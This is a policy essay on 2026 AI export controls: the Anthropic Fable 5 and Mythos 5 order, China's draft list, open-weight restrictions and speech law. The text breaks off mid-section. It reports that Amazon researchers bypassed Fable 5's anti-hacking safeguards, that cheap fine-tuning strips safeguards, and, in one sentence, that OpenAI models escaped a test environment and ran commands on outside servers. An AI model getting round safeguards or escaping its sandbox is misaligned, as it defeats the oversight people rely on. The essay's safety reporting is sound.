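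A replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule seemed close in early 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips and confirmed that officials had never enforced the repealed rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau removed 4E091 but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide claim over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

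Nothing has replaced 4E091, so no entry on the Commerce Control List now covers the weights of general-purpose models. The new rule regulates only chips and the data centres that use them. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that the remaining controls on AI software were narrow and aimed at specialised closed programs.

Export law still applies to weights. As Cremean explains, American items not named on the control list are still subject to restrictions on particular buyers and uses. A company may not knowingly send even an unlisted item to certain military users or weapons programmes. The bureau can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Encryption exporters could tell from published rules which products needed a licence. As of December 2026, AI developers have no published threshold to plan around, and may not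 learn that a model needs a licence until they receive a letter.

Congress has made it harder to restore a broad list. Before officials control an emerging technology, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires them to consider whether foreigners are developing it too, how the control would affect American developers, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean argues that most controls on AI software would do badly on that test. The argument is strong for published algorithms and models with an open equivalent, but much weaker for the weights of a closed model that no foreign developer has matched, which are the only weights 4E091 was meant to cover.

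### China's draft list

China may soon have broader controls on AI models than the United States. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed licensing exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says it aims partly to prevent misuse.

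The draft resembles the AI Diffusion Rule in two ways. It would cover a company that deploys a restricted model on computers overseas, but not one that serves foreign users through a website, an app or an API. It would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so the published weights of Kimi K3 should be exempt.

The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a Chinese developer might need permission before publishing a new model that uses a listed technology. Under the American AI Diffusion Rule, developers could publish weights without permission, and publication removed the weights from control. If the final list requires permission, China will control releases that the American rule exempted. The effect could be large because Chinese companies now produce the leading open-weight models.

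The list is a draft that officials may still change. Meanwhile, exporters of the 23 technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft therefore already places a duty on companies, which the AI Diffusion Rule never did in practice.

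## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models on 12 June 2026 with an is-informed letter, which requires a single company to get an export licence for a named item. The department withdrew the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic regarded its Mythos models as too good at hacking for general release. From April, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations an early version so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials reportedly suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, and the NSA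 began urging emergency export controls. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing, but the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce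 Department's power to license exports.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

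Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials called Anthropic at 1 pm the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The company objected, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could have either model. That term covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so it included many of Anthropic's employees.

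Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and by about ten o'clock the company had cut off all users. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained restricted. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. At that point, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for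 a set of American organisations and was seeking approval for its other Glasswing partners.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason. The fear may have been sound, but it does not explain why a Canadian lawyer or a British government laboratory needed a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless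 of country.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The act also sets out a process for identifying such technologies, which includes interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He was describing the usual practice for is-informed letters, which does not establish what the act requires for emerging technologies.

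Even if Lutnick used both provisions properly, they gave him power only over exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither provision shows that access to a model is an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or a release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country, known as a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when a foreign person receives it in a spoken or written exchange.

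When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model computes an answer on a server and sends back text. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The House probably would not have needed the bill if the bureau already had that power.

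The government's best reply is that if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation, then access to the answers might amount to access to the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with the rule on object code. Giving source code to a foreign engineer in California is a deemed export, but giving object code is not. The distinction makes sense because source code shows how a program works, while object code lets someone run the program without learning much about how to build another. A determined engineer can slowly and with difficulty work backwards from object code to source code. The regulators do not treat that possibility as a release, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count as one.

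This analogy is imperfect if distillation is as widespread as Anthropic's accusations suggest. But distilling a model takes a very large number of its answers. The risk of distillation could therefore justify restricting suspicious bulk users, but it is a poor reason to bar all foreigners from using the models at all.

The government could also argue that some individual answers are exports. Rozenshtein (2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) points out that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. Such an answer clearly reaches the user, so this argument avoids the problem of release. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to develop. To justify banning all answers, the government would have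 to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about that.

The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because weights fit the definition of technology best. But those employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted. For its last four days, the order on Mythos 5 therefore applied mainly to outside users, for whom its legal basis was weakest.

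*Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have tried to rely on the published exclusion. This looks like a weak defence because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy. The government had no obviously better law available, either. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for weights did not cover remote use. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

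A customer took these questions to court on 23 June. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion argued, among other things, that the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question as important as how to regulate AI. It dropped the case once the models were back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No judge has therefore decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, and the bureau could use the same theory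 again.

### How dangerous the bypass was

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Sacks wrote, and he refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks found the refusal inconsistent, since Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything, and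 said the first call had included no details of the fault.

Officials may have had other reasons for the order. A person familiar with the matter told the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was publicly delighted by the order, and critics suspected it was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute.

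Anthropic tested whether the bypass had given users anything new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

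The company had an interest in this result, but an outside expert supports it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her, and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary. Kessler told the House committee that the department had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, and named its Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong.

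The finding about weaker models is a better response to the Amazon report than to the government's broader fear. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of safeguards, and the company concedes that probably nobody can make them impossible to bypass. No one had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but an official who had just learned of a narrow one might reasonably worry about the next. That worry would justify closer testing more easily than a worldwide shutdown at 90 minutes' notice.

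Many security specialists thought the shutdown itself was the greater danger. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 of them signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Willison's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026) relays Moussouris's related argument that a model that cannot do what Amazon's researchers got it to do would also be worse at repairing software.

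SecurityWeek reported that the signatories also wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This makes the order look less necessary but also less harmful, since defenders could use other models for those 18 days. The lasting harm may come from the change Anthropic made to end the dispute. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and this blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before and passes them to an older model.

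### The comparison with PGP

Zvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Moussouris, who saw a resemblance to the encryption disputes, joked about printing 1990s-style T-shirts with the words "this shirt is a munition". *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) makes the comparison seriously and argues that control is not feasible because a trained model is a file that anyone can send.

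That describes PGP and open-weight models, but the weights of Fable 5 had never been published. Every customer lost access to the model less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, whereas PGP's users had their own copies. Also, only one company had to comply with the order. Anthropic was American, faced criminal penalties and had filed to sell shares to the public, so it was never likely to resist as a loose network of volunteers might.

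The order was easy to enforce only when applied more broadly than Lutnick had written it, which cut off Americans too. The encryption controls of the 1990s had a similar side effect on American users. A provider could obey a future order more precisely by verifying its users' nationality, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people.

### What the order achieved

Lutnick's stated aim was to keep the models from foreign military intelligence services. In a narrow sense he succeeded, because nobody could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's service for 18 days. But Anthropic already blocked access from China, and the order could not retrieve anything that a hostile user had copied beforehand. It also left GPT-5.5 available. In an earlier test by Britain's AI Security Institute, that model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.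 An early version of Mythos had done so more often. A spy agency that lost access to Fable 5 would have had a weaker but still useful substitute.

The order was more useful to officials as a means of pressure. Anthropic promised them earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process. One person familiar with the events told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". The president had declined to authorise such a regime in the executive order issued ten days before the letter.

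It is uncertain whether this made anyone safer. Earlier testing could catch a dangerous fault before release, but developers have no published standard to meet. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, found the policy incoherent. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes him as saying that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was also letting advanced chips go to China.

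Competitors moved quickly to attract Anthropic's customers. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of "the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents all three as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but large models take more than a few days to train, so these must have been nearly ready already. There is also no evidence that any of them equalled Mythos at hacking. They could replace Anthropic's models for ordinary work such as coding, so they weakened the order's commercial effect more than its military purpose.

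Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The Chinese models' share rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the order, and low prices are a more likely cause than fear of US restrictions. But the order did give foreign buyers another reason to switch.

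Allied governments were among those cut off. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares American control of hosted models with China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he expects some countries to accept weaker models, often Chinese ones, rather than depend on a supplier that could cut them off at any time. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that allies are already "routing around the United States" and proposes a review agency with published findings, time limits and court oversight to win back their confidence.

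In the 1990s, an export ban could stop foreign customers from buying the next version of an encryption product, but the copy they already owned would keep working. Customers of a hosted model, by contrast, can lose access in the middle of a job. That makes an order like Lutnick's enforceable and gives other countries a reason to prefer open-weight models, which no such order could switch off.

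## Restricting open-weight releases

A government that wants to limit an open-weight model has to either act before the developer publishes it or deal with whoever hosts, runs or pays for the copies.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

Anthropic could add its new classifier to Fable 5 for every user at once. Moonshot can't do this for Kimi K3, because even if it publishes a corrected version, anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards by training it further. The developer also can't see what users are doing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) gives this as the reason closed developers spend so much on preventing theft.

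Zimmermann was in the same position with PGP, but users of an encryption program want its flaws repaired because the flaws endanger them. AI is harder in this respect because a missing safeguard endangers other people, and a criminal has good reason to keep the unrepaired copy.

People also adapt published models and release the results. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, many of them adaptations of earlier ones. A ban on one specific file would soon fail to cover the models adapted from it, so officials would have to define how much retraining makes a banned model a new one.

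### What people mean by a ban

The word "ban" can refer to at least five measures, which bind different people.

| Measure | Whom a US rule would bind | Closest encryption counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding release | American developers | The 1996 rule that treated posting code online as an export | Established companies obeyed; strong code spread anyway; officials gave up in 2000 |
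| Testing before release | American developers, and foreign ones if their governments agree | The one-time product review of 2000 | Companies complied, and exports grew |
| Barring domestic firms from using foreign models | American companies | A 1997 proposal in Congress to outlaw encryption without access for the police, including imports | Never became law |
| Liability for hosts | Download sites and cloud companies | The duty on websites to take precautions against foreign downloads | Copies reached other countries regardless |
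| Sanctions on developers | Anyone who does business with the listed company | No close counterpart | Untested |

Only a ban on release, or a pre-release test that a model can fail, keeps weights from becoming public. A partial ban that let Americans but not Chinese users download a model would hardly work. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the file, which would end open release. Even then, one approved user could pass the file on. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned exporting AI models to China or importing them from it, including open models.

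The same essay favors judging each model by its marginal risk. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon might be released only to vetted researchers, while most others would stay open. The encryption review of 2000 shows that companies will tolerate a check before release, but it is a weak precedent for this proposal because officials had already decided to approve nearly every product, so few companies had much to lose by submitting one. Companies would be more likely to resist a safety test that sometimes blocked a release.

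Barring domestic firms from using foreign models would be the easiest measure to enforce, because large companies obey the law and their software suppliers are easy to trace. The US government never told Americans which encryption they could use. A House committee approved the 1997 proposal, but Congress did not pass it.

An essay in Lawfare mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. "Hosting" can mean storing the file for others to download or running the model for customers. Liability for storage would probably fail, as download restrictions did with PGP. MIT offered PGP only to people who said they were in the United States or Canada, but copies soon turned up in Europe. Liability for running the model would have more effect, at least for a model as large as Kimi K3, which most users can run only on rented chips. The European Union has moved in this direction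 with its revised product liability directive, which, according to Gomes, covers companies that deploy modified models.

Sanctions would affect a developer's business more than its published models. Stout (2026) examines the legal tools in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. The Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations, restricts what Americans may send to a listed company but does not stop them from downloading its free model. The president can block many foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the act exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they halted parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Orders against services and transactions, like those that forced the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky out of the American market, are more likely to be upheld in court.

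Stout also argues that open-weight models have no revenue to cut off. A downloadable file earns nothing, but the company that releases it may sell hosted access, need investors and want American chips. Sanctions on Moonshot could therefore delay its next model, although Kimi K3 would remain available.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the full weights later. By then, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, the model had narrowly beaten Claude Fable 5 on a web programming leaderboard. Stout quotes a more reserved assessment, that it was "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026.

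Within days, Axios reported that the Trump administration was looking for ways to make Chinese models less attractive to American companies. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. It adds that a year earlier the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which it says would effectively have blocked American access to their technology. By Stout's reading of the law, listing them would not have blocked downloads.

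On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He also accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations could follow. If Kratsios was right about the distillation, Fable's answers can hardly have shaped more than the last stage of Kimi K3's training, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days in June and then only since 1 July. As Stout observes, both accusations concerned how Moonshot had obtained answers and chips. They would have been just as serious if Moonshot had kept the weights secret.

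American companies responded to the threat of restrictions with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Many of them stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers, and most of the software companies on the list would like a cheap alternative to closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), even though both sell mostly closed models.

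The letter makes a commercial case and a security case. Open weights let a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for routine work. Cloud companies, chipmakers and developers face more competition. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and aren't tied to one supplier. The signatories asked for more computing power for researchers, shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted the law to deal separately with unlawful copying.

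On security, they conceded that a developer loses control of published weights and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They replied that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly strong models, and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company's staff. Closed models can also fail. Three days before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, while a free model on each machine could look for phishing emails and signs of intrusion.

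The letter's main precedent is the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considers this comparison misleading. It argues that outside review generally makes open software safer, whereas open weights let users easily remove a model's protections. Both effects are real, because the same file lets researchers find faults and criminals remove safeguards. Which matters more depends on the model's abilities, and the letter says little about how models' abilities might differ.

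Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not address either danger that worried him. An authoritarian army could train a model in secret and never release it, and a restriction on "legitimate US businesses" would be unlikely to stop terrorists. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

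He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, and wanted tests before release to settle the question.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American developers from competition but said this was never his goal. His proposal does not entirely remove the suspicion, because equal treatment could still keep the most capable open models off the market while their closed rivals passed. If a hosted model fails a test, its provider can add a filter and try again, but users can remove filters from an open model, so it has to be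 safe without them. Keeping those open models off the market may be right if the danger is real, but it would still benefit Anthropic.

The two sides agreed more than the publicity suggested. The signatories favoured rigorous evaluation, with protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They and Amodei differed mainly over who should bear the risk while the evidence was uncertain. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a company can withdraw a faulty product, but once weights are published, evidence of harm comes too late to stop that model and can only inform the decision about the next one.

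Mark MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) took a middle position, proposing mandatory safety testing for models from any country. An essay in Tech Policy Press also opposed a ban, calling it "a terrible idea", but said the industry campaign had gone too far if it aimed to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk.

### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

Gomes expects people who lose access to a legal model to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies or suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would know less about how people use AI than before. He expects more users to stay where auditors can see them under a policy that restricts some models but offers subsidised access to others on monitored servers.

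His evidence includes a spring 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people ignore their employers' bans when a tool is useful and easy to access. It is weaker evidence about weights, because the forbidden tools were public services, and running a large model in secret takes far more effort than opening a website. A law-abiding company that lost access to Qwen would probably buy an American model instead. The argument is stronger for people who can't afford one, or who live in countries where American companies might cut them off.

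Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. When Qi and colleagues removed safeguards for less than 20 cents, they did so on a hosted OpenAI model, using OpenAI's own customisation service. But OpenAI could inspect the training examples or close the customer's account, and the developer of a published model can't do either.

### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The accusations against Moonshot suggest two possible chokepoints, both involving supplies that a developer needs before it has a model to publish.

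One thing to guard is the answers from a stronger model. Stout thinks the company that sells them is best placed to do this, since it sees the accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Anthropic tightened its defences in October, partly by stopping users from editing the earlier part of a conversation. Such edits could expose the model's reasoning.

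The other is rented chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted worldwide in November. Stout is sceptical of chip controls, calling them "expensive speed bumps". Even on that view, they can delay the next Kimi model, whereas it is too late for any rule about downloads to delay the current one.

### Foreign supply

American encryption companies argued that foreign customers could buy equally strong products elsewhere, and they had good evidence. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. By then the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone who looked for it.

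The argument is in one way even stronger for open-weight models, because the leading suppliers are already foreign. The Centre for Future Generations reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate worldwide use of open-weight models, while the best American systems remain closed. If Congress banned American developers from publishing weights, a university in Nairobi could still use Kimi K3. An August 2026 essay in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open models would steer other countries to Chinese ones without slowing China's progress. A Brookings commentary calls policies that impede domestic open models the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. That claim seems overstated, given the strength of America's closed models and its lead in chips.

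Foreign supply makes it pointless to restrict an American model that is no better than Kimi K3, but it is no reason to publish a much more dangerous one, since nobody abroad offers an equivalent yet.

The foreign supply is also much more concentrated than it was for encryption. Officials in the 1990s would have had to persuade dozens of governments to restrain hundreds of companies, some very small. Today a handful of Chinese developers publish the strongest open models, and their government could stop them. In *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues warn that the wide adoption of Chinese models may change which countries the world relies on for technology. If the Chinese releases stopped, a school or ministry would keep the model it had downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for a better one.

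American officials once assumed that other countries would be using American weights. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, studied the effects of publishing those weights. It feared that rival countries could use them to strengthen their armies and intelligence services, but thought that publishing them could also deepen ties with allies and developing countries. It advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights for the time being. By 2026, officials were more worried about Americans using Chinese weights.

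### What China may do with its own models

Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness", and he also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks many people overlooked the call for security and heard a promise that Chinese releases would continue. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and Webster concludes that they have not decided how to balance the two for open models.

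So far, Chinese officials have evidently judged that the benefits of open releases outweigh the risks. Open releases have brought Chinese companies attention, investors and talent, and put their technology into products around the world. They also suit developers who are short of chips, because customers run the models on their own hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead officials to restrict releases, since the authorities already monitor online life closely and a capable model takes expensive equipment to run. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to do so. British and American government testers judged Kimi K3's offensive abilities to be well behind those of the best closed models, which may explain why Chinese officials allowed its release.

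China was discussing restrictions before Kimi K3 appeared. In a July policy brief, FDD (2026) described a debate in Beijing between confidence in the country's open developers and concern about what their best models could do. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and drive away foreign users. The commerce ministry's October draft exempted technology that is already public, but it did not settle the debate. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a potential shift away from China's longstanding support for openness and considered the effects on other countries' independence.

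If China restricted its best models, the main practical objection to American limits on release would be much weaker. Amodei's proposal also needs China's cooperation, because he accepts that testing would have to be worldwide to work. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. Governments had no such shared interest in encryption, since each wanted strong ciphers for itself and weak ones for everyone else.

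### American policy at the end of 2026

The administration has become stricter with American closed models than with Chinese open ones. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported in July that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest American models. The White House replied that it does not approve releases. By October it had a framework for releases but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result de facto licensing and notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. This uncertainty is a particular problem for an American company planning an open release, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards.

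The US government has taken much milder measures against Chinese open models. Zhou found that by mid-October it had put none of their developers on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. The government was relying on purchasing bans, AI companies' own defences against distillation and support for American open models. As of early December, private US companies could still legally download and use Chinese weights.

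In November, Reuters reported that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a rule making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The story gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* also names the delivery company DoorDash. Officials hoped to embarrass companies into switching without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Such a rule might win American developers some customers, but it would not affect criminals who have a copy of Kimi K3.

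## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A US law that banned developers from publishing weights, or required them to get a licence first, would almost certainly be challenged in court. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and opponents would argue that a file of weights is speech. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the NTIA says the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. People who take this view usually cite three appeals court decisions from 1999 to 2001 and sum them up as "code is speech", though none of the three courts ruled that broadly.

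### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised Snuffle, a way of turning a one-way hash function into a cipher. (Such a function condenses an input into a short output from which nobody can practically recover the original.) The export rules covered ciphers but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction was absurd. He described Snuffle in an academic paper and in less than four pages of source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish either one, and he sued.

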